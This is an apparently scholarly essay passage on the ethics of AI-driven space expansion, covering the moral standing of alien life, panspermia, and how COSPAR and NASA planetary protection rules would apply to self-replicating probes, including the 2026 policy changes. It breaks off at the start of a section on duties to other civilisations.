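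People who deny that microbes have standing can still have reasons to protect them. Persson compares alien microbes to a vase that has been in a family for generations. The vase has no interests, yet its owners may value it for itself and not just for holding flowers. People might likewise value alien microbes simply because they are unlike anything on Earth, or for what biologists could learn from them. This would explain why engineers kill Earth bacteria on spacecraft bound for Mars, without implying that a Martian microbe matters more than one from Earth. In *Ethics and Space* (2013), Margaret McLean argues for respecting alien microbes based on the Christian belief that creation is good in itself.

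The scientific value of alien microbes depends on how rare they are. The first ones found would be extremely valuable, but biologists might learn almost nothing from the billionth planet of similar microbes. If life begins on most habitable planets, which has about an even chance of being true according to the 2018 version of the Drake equation, scientific value would justify preserving only a good sample of living planets, and the rest could be dismantled. The case for protecting them all depends on the view that microbes or their ecosystems matter for their own sake.

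### Animals that can feel

Biocentrists and sentientists agree that animals that can suffer have moral standing. Persson stresses that, for a sentientist, an animal's origin makes no difference, so an interest of a given strength counts equally whether it belongs to a human, a badger or a creature on another planet. A badger has no interest in moving to a city apartment, so counting interests equally does not mean treating every creature alike.

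Granting alien animals moral standing does not put every inhabited planet off limits. A utilitarian would weigh the animals' interests against the settlers' and might allow settlement if the settlers' needs were greater or if the settlers could leave the animals at least as well off as before. Settlers who could use any of a billion lifeless planets instead would have trouble showing that their needs were greater.

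The hardest problem for sentientism is finding out which aliens can feel and what is good or bad for them. On Earth, people judge this by an animal's similarities to themselves, such as nerves, cries and attempts to escape. An alien animal might have none of these. Persson therefore recommends studying unfamiliar creatures from a distance before interacting with them. A self-replicating probe that starts mining when it arrives would leave no time for such study.

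Ecocentrists object that sentientists overlook the value of species. If the last members of a rare plant species were competing with a few common animals, many ecocentrists would save the plants. The philosopher Tom Regan called this kind of reasoning "environmental fascism", because it sacrifices sentient individuals for the good of a whole, such as a species, that cannot suffer.

### Technological beings and machines

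A species that builds spacecraft would probably have language and the ability to reason, so anyone who thinks humans matter because of these abilities should accept that such aliens matter too. Persson points out that if standing depends on reason and some aliens reason far better than we do, they might see us much as we see other animals. Some philosophers instead think that moral duties arise from cooperation. Aliens might be too different from us to cooperate, and on this view neither side would then owe the other anything.

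For a sentientist, the question is whether these aliens have any experiences at all. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that we should assume they do unless we have a specific reason for doubt. The argument concerns species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and has three steps:

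1. At least a thousand such species have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe, which is about one per billion galaxies.
2. If humans were among the very few that were conscious, we would be extraordinarily lucky. Astronomers assume that Earth has no special place in the universe, and we should assume the same about our minds.
3. We would not need much luck to be among a conscious 10 per cent. But it would be odd if some species were conscious and others were not for no reason, so we should expect a striking difference between them. Without evidence of one, we should treat each species as conscious.

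The evidence could still point the other way. For example, Schwitzgebel and Pober would have doubts about aliens that could not learn flexibly or that turned out to be solid wood inside.

A simple example shows how strong the argument could be. Suppose there are a thousand species, and either all of them are conscious or only one is, with nothing to indicate which. If only one is, the chance that it would be humans is one in a thousand. The fact that humans are conscious therefore favours the first possibility by a thousand to one.

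The strongest objection is the one Carter made about life. Only a conscious species could notice that it was conscious, and any such species would make the same discovery. If the evidence is only that some species is conscious, it is equally probable under both hypotheses and favours neither. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that we can define observers by their behaviour. A species without consciousness could still do astronomy and write philosophy, so they include it in the group to which we compare ourselves. Whether it belongs there is another form of the reference class problem.

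The first step is also open to doubt. Pober and Schwitzgebel support it with a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy, but such estimates are guesses. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model gives a 38 per cent chance that humanity is currently alone in the observable universe. If there were only two technological species, humans would not need much luck to be the only conscious one. However, this objection would be weakest when the question became practical, because a probe meeting another civilisation would be good evidence that civilisations are common.

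The argument can also apply to animals. People disagree about which animals on Earth are conscious, but Schwitzgebel and Pober say that whichever ones a person counts as conscious, that person should expect alien animals of similar complexity to be conscious too. Both conclusions are about consciousness, but Persson's sentientism also requires experiences that feel good or bad. A strict sentientist would therefore give no moral standing to a conscious being that perceived the world without pleasure or pain.

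Machines need separate treatment because people often design them to seem conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober's simplest example is a toy that says "hello". A person who says "hello" usually intends to greet someone. The toy says it only because its designers knew how children would react to something that sounds like a person, so the sound is no evidence of any intention. Schwitzgebel and Pober think the same is largely true of today's language models, whose initial training rewards them for matching human text. They argue that humanlike behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness in such machines, but they do not claim that the machines lack it.

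*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects to this kind of unequal treatment. We cannot observe other people's consciousness directly, so we infer it from their behaviour. If we suspend judgement about a machine that behaves exactly as people do, consistency seems to require suspending judgement about people too. Schwitzgebel and Pober can reply that behaviour is stronger evidence when imitation does not explain it, as with a baby's cry, which is not copied from others to please an audience.

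On this reasoning, we might have better grounds for thinking that alien machines are conscious than that our own are. Schwitzgebel and Pober expect a civilisation to build probes that explore, repair themselves and handle emergencies, and see little reason for it to build probes that imitate anyone. But a civilisation might build machines that imitate its own members, as people have done, and an outsider might be unable to tell which features were imitation.

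A machine might also show no behaviour that we could recognise. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists find a featureless white cube on the Moon that gives off an unusual pattern of heat. They eventually work out how to interact with an agent inside it. Their success does not show that the agent is conscious, but they can at least discern its purposes and respond to them, roughly as people can with an octopus. A probe programmed to treat anything motionless as raw material would have dismantled the cube before anyone discovered the agent.

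### How probable must sentience be?

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that a being deserves at least some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient, meaning that it can feel. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), Sebo and Robert Long suggest that a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Such a being's interests can still count for less than those of a being that is certainly sentient.

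In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch calls a creature a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify and reduce the risks to the creature's welfare. He sets no numerical threshold. He argues that people should take precautions in proportion to those risks, with panels of ordinary citizens helping to decide which precautions are proportionate. If the evidence falls short but more research might change that, the creature can be a priority for investigation.

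Suppose a probe found unfamiliar creatures moving in an alien sea. It would have to give them some weight immediately under Sebo's proposal if they had a one in a thousand chance of being sentient. Under Birch's, it might have to investigate first, because nobody would yet know what could harm them. The danger of Birch's approach is that creatures too strange to study would never become candidates, even if they suffered greatly.

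A different problem with Sebo's threshold is that it may give no weight to a chance just below one in a thousand. This matters for a plan that covers a whole galaxy. Suppose a million planets have unfamiliar organisms, and each planet has an independent one in 10,000 chance of having sentient life. No single planet would reach the threshold, yet about a hundred of them would probably have creatures that can suffer. Planners should therefore apply the threshold to the expansion plan as a whole. Microbes are different because the main doubt is whether any microbe can feel. If the answer is no, it applies on every planet, so adding more planets does not make sentient microbes more likely.

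Dropping the threshold altogether would also have a strange result. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ microbes. If each counted in proportion to even a one-in-a-billion chance of sentience, together they would count as much as 10²¹ certainly sentient beings, unless microbes' feelings were extremely faint. Their interests would outweigh those of all humans and other animals on the planet combined.

### Life that has not arisen yet

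Dismantling a planet of microbes could prevent a civilisation from evolving there a billion years later. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone who exists at some time, preventing that civilisation is not wrong, because its members never exist. Similarly, most people think that a couple who decide against having a child do not wrong the child they would have had.

Expansion could also change which civilisation evolves. Suppose a probe strips a young planet of most of its accessible metal, and two billion years later intelligent beings evolve there. Their lives are worth living, but worse than the lives others would have had on the untouched planet. The mining changed the course of evolution, so none of these beings would have existed without it. It did not make them worse off, so it is hard to explain how it wronged them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and its best-known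 discussion is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In reply, Parfit compared outcomes instead of asking who is worse off. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than others would have had. The mining is then wrong even though it has no victim. Some philosophers extend this reasoning to cases where the numbers differ, so losing a whole civilisation can also make the outcome worse. If one microbe planet in a million would produce a civilisation, dismantling a million such planets would prevent one civilisation on average.

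One objection to the extended view is that, if only the number of good lives matters, settlers could fully make up for preventing a civilisation by creating as many equally good lives. The view may also imply a duty to create as many happy lives as possible, which many philosophers reject.

Another reply is that an act can wrong people by bringing them into existence in conditions that violate their rights, even if their lives are worth living. If the probe had left behind machines that would attack anyone who evolved there, the victims could complain, even though they owed their existence to the probe's visit. But a civilisation that never evolves would have no such complaint. Taken alone, this reply would perversely allow an expanding civilisation to avoid wronging future inhabitants by sterilising a planet completely instead of leaving it damaged.

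Someone could avoid that result without counting possible people by arguing that the wrong is done to what exists now. Rolston's view that nature's projects deserve respect could apply to a biosphere with a long history and an open future, so destroying it would be wrong even if it would never have produced anything more complex than microbes. But this argument requires Rolston's kind of ecocentrism, and Persson's objection that nothing matters to an ecosystem still applies.

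### A sterile planet that could be seeded

Sivula argues for directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending life to other planets. Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarfs will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, sending microbes to planets around such stars could preserve it for far longer than Earth can. Sivula supports the claim that life is valuable in itself with a version of Richard Routley's last man example. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will soon die painlessly, and could save some of it but doesn't bother. Many people think this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to suffer from it.

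How desirable seeding is depends on what has value and how common life already is. Before considering the harm seeding might do, Sivula reaches roughly these conclusions.

| What is valuable in itself | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | The galaxy is full of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed |
| Complex or sentient life | Strong reason | Strong reason | Little reason |
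| All life | Strong reason | Depends on whether more life, or more variety, is better | Depends on whether more life, or more variety, is better |

If the only risk were wasting some money, someone unsure which row and column were correct should probably go ahead with seeding. But seeding could also destroy undetected native life or prevent life that would have arisen later. Claudius Gros has suggested reducing both risks by choosing planets where life cannot start on its own. Some planets around red dwarfs may qualify because they had oxygen in their air from the beginning, which could have stopped life from starting there while leaving them suitable for organisms from elsewhere.

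A more serious risk is that seeding would succeed. Microbes might eventually evolve into animals, and wild animals on Earth suffer a great deal. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. In a stable population, only two offspring per pair survive to breed on average, so nearly all the rest die young. Many die before they can feel anything, but most of the others starve or are eaten. Tomasik argues that people who ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature should ask themselves the same question before they create an ecosystem.

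O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering on a seeded planet would be predictable, because it results from natural selection rather than bad luck on Earth. An undated draft, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, adds that evolution favours pain because it is an effective way to make animals avoid injury, illness and predators. Neither argument proves that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature. Whether it does depends partly on how much pleasure, if any, could make up for being eaten alive, and partly on facts about animals that biologists do not know.

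O'Brien's second argument, which does not depend on that balance, is that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents do to their children. Nobody who seeded a planet could fulfil these duties, because they would have been dead for perhaps billions of years by the time any animals evolved. A defender of seeding could reply that the animals would otherwise never have existed, so those with lives worth living have not been wronged. This is the non-identity problem again, so O'Brien's argument needs something like the reply based on rights, that creating someone can wrong them even if their life is worth living.

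Some supporters of seeding see it as insurance. The forum post *does utilitarian longtermism imply directed panspermia* proposes sending out enough microbes that intelligence would probably evolve again if humanity destroyed itself. Mautner suggests seeding a few hundred planetary systems and including organisms with complex cells to give evolution a head start.

Under the hard-steps model, seeding planets would probably be poor insurance. Suppose intelligence requires six hard steps, each with an average waiting time ten times as long as a planet stays habitable. Sending complex cells might skip two of them, but the chance of intelligence evolving on a given seeded planet would still be only about one in 240,000. With 300 seeded planets, the chance of it evolving on at least one would be about one in 800. The odds would be better on planets that stay habitable much longer. But animals need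 fewer steps than civilisations, so seeding would probably produce many more planets with animals than with civilisations able to help them.

Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on seeding planets until people can predict the long-term results well enough. Sivula also concludes that people should hold off for now. Humanity might die out before it sends anything, but waiting leaves open the option of seeding planets later, whereas a biosphere may be impossible to remove once it has spread across a planet. Delay is therefore reasonable even for someone who thinks seeding is more likely than not to be good.

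### A biosphere full of suffering

If a probe instead finds a planet where animals have already evolved, and most of them die young and in pain, biocentrists and ecocentrists would want to protect the planet. A sentientist would agree that the animals have moral standing, but might wonder whether they would be better off not existing.

A utilitarian who judged that suffering outweighed happiness in an alien biosphere would seem to have a reason to destroy it painlessly, even if nobody wanted the planet's material. Supporters of seeding planets with life sometimes object that if wild animals' lives are too bad to create, we should also wipe out the wild animals on Earth, which they consider absurd.

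*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument and replies by analogy that it is wrong to conceive a child while intending to abandon it, but it doesn't follow that anyone should kill orphans. Killing an existing animal usually overrides its efforts to stay alive, whereas deciding not to create an animal overrides nothing. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than not creating can give this answer. A strict utilitarian, who compares only the results, would find it harder to do so and would have to rely on uncertainty about what the animals feel, or on the chance that someone could later improve their lives.

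After centuries of watching wild animals on Earth, biologists still disagree about whether life is good for them on balance. A probe would have to make the same judgement about creatures with unfamiliar bodies and brains, perhaps within a few years of arriving. If its makers wanted the planet for building material, they would also have a strong motive to conclude that the animals were better off dead.

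## Planetary protection rules and how far they reach

Space agencies already send spacecraft to places that may have life, so they cannot wait for philosophers to agree about which alien life has moral standing. For about sixty years they have followed practices called planetary protection, which deal with forward contamination (carrying Earth life to another world) and backward contamination (bringing alien life to Earth). These are the only working rules for how to act when nobody knows whether a world has life.

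### The treaty and the policy

The legal basis for planetary protection is Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", a term the treaty does not define, and to avoid damaging Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. States must also consider the interests of other parties to the treaty in space, and consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with those parties' activities. States owe these two duties only to other parties, so inhabitants of another planet could not invoke them.

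Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what private companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The United States would therefore have to answer for a SpaceX landing on Mars. But supervision can fail. The Israeli lander Beresheet was carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny and very hardy animals, when it crashed on the Moon in 2019. An American foundation had added them without telling the lander's operators.

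The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns Article IX into technical guidance. COSPAR (2026) describes its current policy as voluntary and "non-legally binding". COSPAR (2024) introduced that wording so that nobody would call the policy mandatory for treaty compliance. The policy still has influence because agencies write it into their own requirements. For example, the Chinese developers of Tianwen-3, a mission to bring back samples from Mars, have told COSPAR that they are following it.

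COSPAR sorts missions into five categories, depending on where they are going and what they will do there.

| Category | Missions | Examples of targets | Main guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for research on the origin of life | Mercury, Io, some asteroids | Very few |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest, if the chance of spoiling research there is remote | The Moon, Venus, comets, Jupiter | Mostly record-keeping |
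| III | Flybys and orbiters, if the chance is significant | Mars, icy worlds | Clean assembly and a low risk of crashing |
| IV | Landers, if the chance is significant | Mars, icy worlds | Limits on microbes or on the probability of contamination |
| V | Any mission that returns to Earth | Samples from Mars or the Moon | Strict containment for Mars, none for the Moon |

An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 500,000 bacterial spores, which are dormant cells that can survive harsh conditions. Its surfaces may hold no more than 300,000 of these, and no more than 300 per square metre on average. To estimate the number, technicians take samples from the spacecraft, heat them to 80°C for 15 minutes, and count what grows over the next three days. If there are too many, engineers can clean or bake the parts. NASA's example is heating a rover's wiring to 150°C for 25 hours.

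Much stricter limits apply to missions that look for living organisms or enter a Special Region, a part of Mars where Earth organisms could probably reproduce. The whole lander may carry at most 30 spores on its surfaces, or engineers can apply that limit only to the parts that touch the samples or the region. COSPAR assumes that reproduction requires a temperature above −28°C and at least half as much available water as pure water has. Places likely to have living Martian organisms also count as Special Regions, but COSPAR has not identified any on those grounds.

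These precautions apply only during the Period of Biological Exploration, which for Mars lasts 50 years from a spacecraft's launch. An orbiter that has not met the spore limits must have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting Mars in its first 20 years, and at most a 5 per cent chance in the next 30.

### What the rules protect

According to the research institute IDA, planetary protection began in the late 1950s, when scientists worried that careless exploration would spoil their own research. If a spacecraft took bacteria to Mars, a later mission might mistake them for Martian life. The policy still has only two aims: research into the origin and evolution of life "must not be compromised", and Earth must be safe from whatever spacecraft bring back. NASA (2022) likewise states that the purpose of preventing forward contamination is "to protect science". COSPAR states on its website that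 the policy does not cover protecting celestial bodies "for their own sake".

The details of the policy fit these aims. The rules for Mars expire after 50 years, and they would have no reason to expire if they existed to benefit Martian microbes. The period for icy worlds is 1,000 years, but COSPAR attributes the difference to how often it expects missions to visit, not to how vulnerable any organisms might be. If scientists found a living thing in a returned sample, they would have to keep it contained or sterilise it, which would kill it. For Category I bodies, the 2024 version added that "no protection of such bodies is warranted".

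Keeping Mars suitable for research usually protects any Martian organisms as well, since Earth microbes could compete with them or eat them. But the two aims can conflict. A sterile drill could destroy the only colony of microbes on Mars without breaking any limit on spores, and once scientists had collected all the samples they wanted, a policy meant only to protect research would give them no reason to spare the remaining organisms.

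### Proposals to protect more

The 1979 Moon Agreement goes further, requiring its parties to avoid disrupting the "existing balance" of another world's environment, whether by contaminating it or in any other way. This could restrict mining as well as microbial contamination. However, fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

In 2010 COSPAR held a workshop at Princeton on whether to protect planetary environments for ethical as well as scientific reasons. Participants recommended keeping the existing policy and developing a wider one that would also cover harm other than biological contamination. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have proposed parks on Mars where visitors would have to follow stricter rules. Christopher McKay has suggested that explorers should be able to remove any Earth life they bring, in case scientists later discover Martian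 organisms that ought to have the planet to themselves. McKay's approach would let exploration continue while people still disagree about whether microbes have moral standing, but removing Earth microbes would be very difficult if they spread underground.

Other scientists consider even the existing rules excessive. In *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013), Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch point out that meteorites have travelled from Earth to Mars for billions of years. They argue that any Earth microbe able to live on Mars has therefore probably settled there already, and that the rest pose no threat. But a spacecraft could carry microbes that no meteorite has carried, or drill to places that meteorites do not reach. The argument is also much weaker for planets around other stars, because rocks very rarely travel from one planetary system to another.

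Wider rules would also be harder to apply. Engineers can count spores, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a mission disturbs a planet's balance. COSPAR (2025) says its policy should enable exploration of the Solar System, "not prohibit it". Because the policy is voluntary, it has little effect without the support of the space agencies, and it might lose that support if it banned more activities.

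### New rules for icy worlds

In January 2026 COSPAR published its first general policy for icy worlds. Previously it had singled out only two, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, as places that Earth life might contaminate. The new policy covers every nearly round body in the Solar System with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected examples, including Ceres, Titan and Pluto.

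A mission to any of these worlds now starts in Category III or IV. To move it to Category II, its planners must show less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach somewhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism reproduces below that temperature. COSPAR chose temperature as the test because some brines stay liquid below −40°C but are uninhabitable.

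Planners can probably meet this test for Jupiter's moon Ganymede, where calculations suggest that surface material would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm. Meeting it would be very difficult for Europa or Enceladus, which may have water close to the surface. Missions to those moons must instead have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a living Earth organism reaching a warm enough place.

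The policy thus puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat an icy world as unsuitable for life. Most plans for AI-driven expansion instead treat other worlds as empty until someone finds a reason not to.

### A more flexible approach to Mars

The rules for Mars moved further towards flexibility in 2026. NASA had already loosened some of its guidelines for the Moon and Mars in 2020 (Axios, *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination*, 2020). In January 2026, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) listed the agency's requirements for robotic missions as expiring on 24 September and reported that NASA had cancelled its interim directive on contamination by human missions to Mars.

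In August, NASA asked for outside experts to join a review team called M-FORCE. The team was to use more than 60 years of data to re-estimate the chances that microbes would escape from a spacecraft, survive on Mars and grow there (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). NASA gave it three months, from September to November. The eight outside members included specialists in microbiology, the Martian atmosphere and law. By late October the team had met in Cleveland and expected to give its findings to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, within weeks (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*).

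By then, Isaacman had already directed NASA to begin moving from detailed limits on microbes to a probability limit of 1 in 10,000 for harmful contamination per mission. Cowing (2026) published the text on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. Missions searching for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman also wants to reduce the threshold further, which, taken literally, would make it stricter. NASA's planetary protection officer was to recommend by December 2026 how to put the changes into practice for every body in the Solar System that NASA explores.

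The new baseline sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of exposing a world to organisms that could survive and multiply there. Isaacman presents this as a return to the limit COSPAR set in the 1960s, but COSPAR's 1964 resolution applied that number to the chance that a lander carried even one living organism. A lander with thousands of spores could meet the new limit, although it would have failed the original one.

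Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that COSPAR's own panel endorsed a similar change for Mars on the same day. Missions could either follow the existing spore limits or show by calculation that their chance of causing contamination over 50 years is no more than 1 in 10,000. The panel sent the proposal to COSPAR's Bureau, which has to approve it. As of 5 December 2026, there were no public reports that the Bureau had done so, or that NASA had issued its recommendations.

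### Can anyone calculate the risk?

To calculate the probability of contamination, engineers follow microbes from the launch pad to a place where they could grow. Suppose a lander has 300,000 spores on its surfaces, and:

- 1 in 100 survives the journey and landing, which leaves 3,000
- 1 in 1,000 of those comes off the spacecraft and escapes the Sun's ultraviolet light, which leaves 3
- 1 in 100,000 of those reaches somewhere warm and wet enough
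- 1 in 10 of those grows

The chance of contamination is then about 3 in a million, well below the limit. But if the last two estimates are each ten times too low, the chance is 3 in 10,000, which is three times the limit.

The main argument for this approach is that the spore limits are a crude guide to the danger. An ordinary lander faces the same limits however likely its spores are to come loose, survive on Mars or reach somewhere they could grow. The standard test also misses microbes that do not grow under its conditions. A committee of the US National Academies had already recommended relaxing the limits for some missions because the Martian surface kills microbes, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Planetary Protection Rules for Mars Could be Relaxed*. Crewed missions make another method more urgent, since astronauts cannot be sterilised as spacecraft can. COSPAR accepts that crews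 will not be able to do everything inside closed systems.

New research also suggests that microbes from a landing site rarely get into later samples. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) models a landing that throws 100 living spores to a height of 100 metres. With no wind, the chance of finding one in a sample of two square centimetres is at most about 1 in 1,000, even within ten metres of the spacecraft. In a light wind, it falls to 1 in 20 million at 500 metres. The model cautiously assumes that no spores die, but the chance close to the spacecraft would rise to about 10 per cent if a landing released 10,000 spores. The study concerns false alarms in samples and does not assess whether microbes could establish themselves on Mars.

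NASA (2026) told COSPAR in January that probabilistic tools for Mars still "need to be developed". COSPAR lists three gaps in knowledge: what kills microbes on Mars, how wind and dust carry them, and what conditions are like in the places they might reach. Spry (2024), in *Planetary protection knowledge gap closure enabling crewed missions to Mars*, concludes that protection is feasible on a crewed mission if researchers first establish how microbes would escape, travel and survive. Engineers can check a spore count before launch, but they may have no way to check a forecast of what will happen to those spores over 50 years.

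People may also choose estimates that suit their plans. A critic quoted by Scientific American around the time of an earlier NASA review warned that nobody eager to explore space welcomes extra cost or delay, and thought that any decision to go against the science should be made openly. Relaxing the rules may save little money in any case. *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (בליזובסקי, 2026) reports a European Space Agency estimate that protection accounts for up to about 5 per cent of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, and less than 1 per cent for an orbiter.

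Exempting missions that search for life does not fully protect their results, because even a perfectly clean rover could find microbes left by a less careful mission years earlier. The timing matters because the Rosalind Franklin rover, which will look for signs of life, and Tianwen-3 are both due to launch in 2028, according to Cowing (2026) in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting*.

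### Why a limit per mission fails for large programmes

A 1 in 10,000 risk is small for one mission, but risks add up. If each of n independent missions has a probability p of contaminating a world, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of contaminations is np. With p at the proposed limit, the results are as follows.

| Missions | Chance of at least one contamination | Expected number |
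|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 100 |

This has hardly mattered so far because there have been few missions. COSPAR originally planned its rules for Mars around a total of 100 missions. According to a COSPAR presentation, space agencies have attempted just over 60, and only 10 spacecraft have made soft landings.

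COSPAR also has a general guideline that, where it has set no other number, the chance of anyone contaminating a given body during its exploration period should be no more than 1 in 1,000. Ten missions to the same planet, each at the 1 in 10,000 limit, would use up that allowance. But the guideline does not limit how many worlds a programme contaminates in total. If probes visited a billion planets once each, with a 1 in 10,000 risk every time, they would contaminate about 100,000 planets while staying within the guideline for each one.

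Self-replicating probes also make it hard to decide what counts as a mission. Suppose a probe builds two copies at its first destination and sends them to two new stars, and each copy does the same. After 30 generations, the probes will have visited just over a billion planetary systems.

If each visit counts as a mission, every probe can meet the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination while the programme contaminates about 107,000 worlds. If only the launch from Earth counts, the limit applies to all the visits combined, so the average risk per visit must be below about 1 in 10 trillion. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure.

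The risk from each probe might fall as the probes multiply, however. A copy built from the rock of another planetary system has never been near Earth, so it could only get Earth microbes from its parent. If the number of probes doubled in each generation and each copy had a tenth of its parent's risk, the expected number of contaminations would never exceed 1.25 times the first probe's risk. With doubling, the total stays bounded only if the risk for each probe falls by more than half in each generation. That risk might not fall at all if microbes could live and grow inside the probes' factories. Probes could also carry native microbes from one planet to another, but COSPAR's numerical limits on forward contamination cover only organisms from Earth.

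The table assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely for machines that copy the same design. Suppose the design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes every probe contaminate the world it visits, and that without the flaw no probe does. A million visits would still contaminate 100 worlds on average, but there would be a 99.99 per cent chance of contaminating none and a 0.01 per cent chance of contaminating all of them. Someone who looked only at the chance of at least one contamination would consider this programme as safe as a single mission.

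A limit on a whole programme would therefore have to cover every descendant of the first probe, and restrict both the chance of any contamination and the number of worlds that one mistake could affect. It would also need either a cap on the number of copies or good evidence that the risk falls fast enough from one generation to the next. If several countries or companies were launching probes, someone would have to divide the allowed risk among them. COSPAR tried this for Mars in the 1960s, when only two countries were sending probes to other planets. It limited the total risk to 1 in 1,000 and gave each spacefaring country a share.

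### Do the rules reach other stars?

The Outer Space Treaty applies to "outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies", and sets no limit on distance. A state that sent a probe to another star would therefore have a duty to avoid harmful contamination there. The Moon Agreement explicitly covers only the Solar System. COSPAR's policy is also about the Solar System. Its categories list no planets around other stars, and it defines contamination as bringing unwanted material to "a Solar System body".

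Even where the treaty applies, a state could hardly meet its duty of continuing supervision of a distant probe. A probe 100 light years away that sent a request to land would wait 200 years for an answer, so its makers would have to settle most questions before launch. The treaty does not mention machines that build other machines. The state that authorised the first launch would presumably be responsible for all the copies, but it might no longer exist when most of them arrived. States can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

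The reasons for COSPAR's policy may not apply to planets around other stars either. In *Why Planetary and Exoplanetary Protection Differ*, Claudius Gros (2019) argues that travel times make protecting these planets a different kind of problem. A trip to Mars takes months, but the spacecraft Gros considers, which weigh several tonnes and travel at about a 300th of the speed of light, would take almost 1,300 years to reach even the nearest star. If protection is meant to keep a planet suitable for research, few people today have much to gain from protecting one that no lander will reach for over a thousand years.

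This argument assumes that spacecraft are slow and that protection is only for the sake of science. At half the speed of light, the slowest speed among Armstrong and Sandberg's designs, the same journey would take about eight and a half years. People might also care about research that their distant descendants will do. And if alien organisms matter for their own sake, harming them is no more acceptable after a long journey.

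The present rules fit interstellar distances poorly. The 50-year period for Mars starts at launch. If it applied to other stars, a probe travelling at half the speed of light to a planet more than 25 light years away would arrive after its obligations had ended.

### Does a sterile machine solve the problem?

A probe that carried no microbes could not cause forward contamination as COSPAR defines it. Machines are easier to sterilise than crews, and centuries of radiation in space might kill any microbes that survived the cleaning. In this respect, expansion by machines would be much safer for alien life than expansion by people.

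Even a sterile machine can change a planet. COSPAR recognises that a spacecraft might create a Special Region, for example if heat from its power supply melted ice. Earth microbes from an earlier mission could then grow there. A machine mining an inhabited planet could also destroy organisms directly by removing the rock or water they lived in.

A self-replicating probe could dismantle a whole planet without exceeding any limit on spores. If the planet was of interest to biologists, this would defeat the purpose of COSPAR's policy, because nobody could then study the origin of life there. But the policy has no numerical limit on how much of a world a mission may use. It is also unclear whether using up a planet counts as "harmful contamination" under the Outer Space Treaty, since contamination normally means adding something harmful, not removing material.

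Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to have robots take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm shows how large this gap is. COSPAR puts missions to Mercury in Category I because the planet is of no direct interest for research on the origin of life. The policy would therefore require almost nothing of the robots' makers, even though they would be destroying a planet.

Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan proposed a limit on this kind of use in *How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?* (2019). They would let people exploit one eighth of the Solar System's accessible resources and leave the rest alone. They chose an eighth because exponential growth is hard to stop in time. If use doubles every 20 years, it goes from an eighth to everything in three doublings, or 60 years. Self-replicating machines could multiply much faster. Armstrong and Sandberg's robots would remove most of Mercury's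 mass in the last four of their 31 years of work, so anyone who wanted to save most of the planet would have to stop them while it still looked almost untouched.

Whether using up a lifeless planet does any harm depends partly on what has moral standing. If only beings that can feel matter for their own sake, using it up harms nobody there, though it may deprive scientists of evidence and later generations of material. Someone who agrees with Holmes Rolston that anything nature has formed deserves respect would object even if the planet had never had any life. The practical difficulty is establishing that the planet is lifeless. If the machine wrongly classified an inhabited planet as lifeless, sterilising the machine before launch would have protected the inhabitants from Earth's microbes but not from the machine's use of their planet.

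## What would be owed to other civilisations

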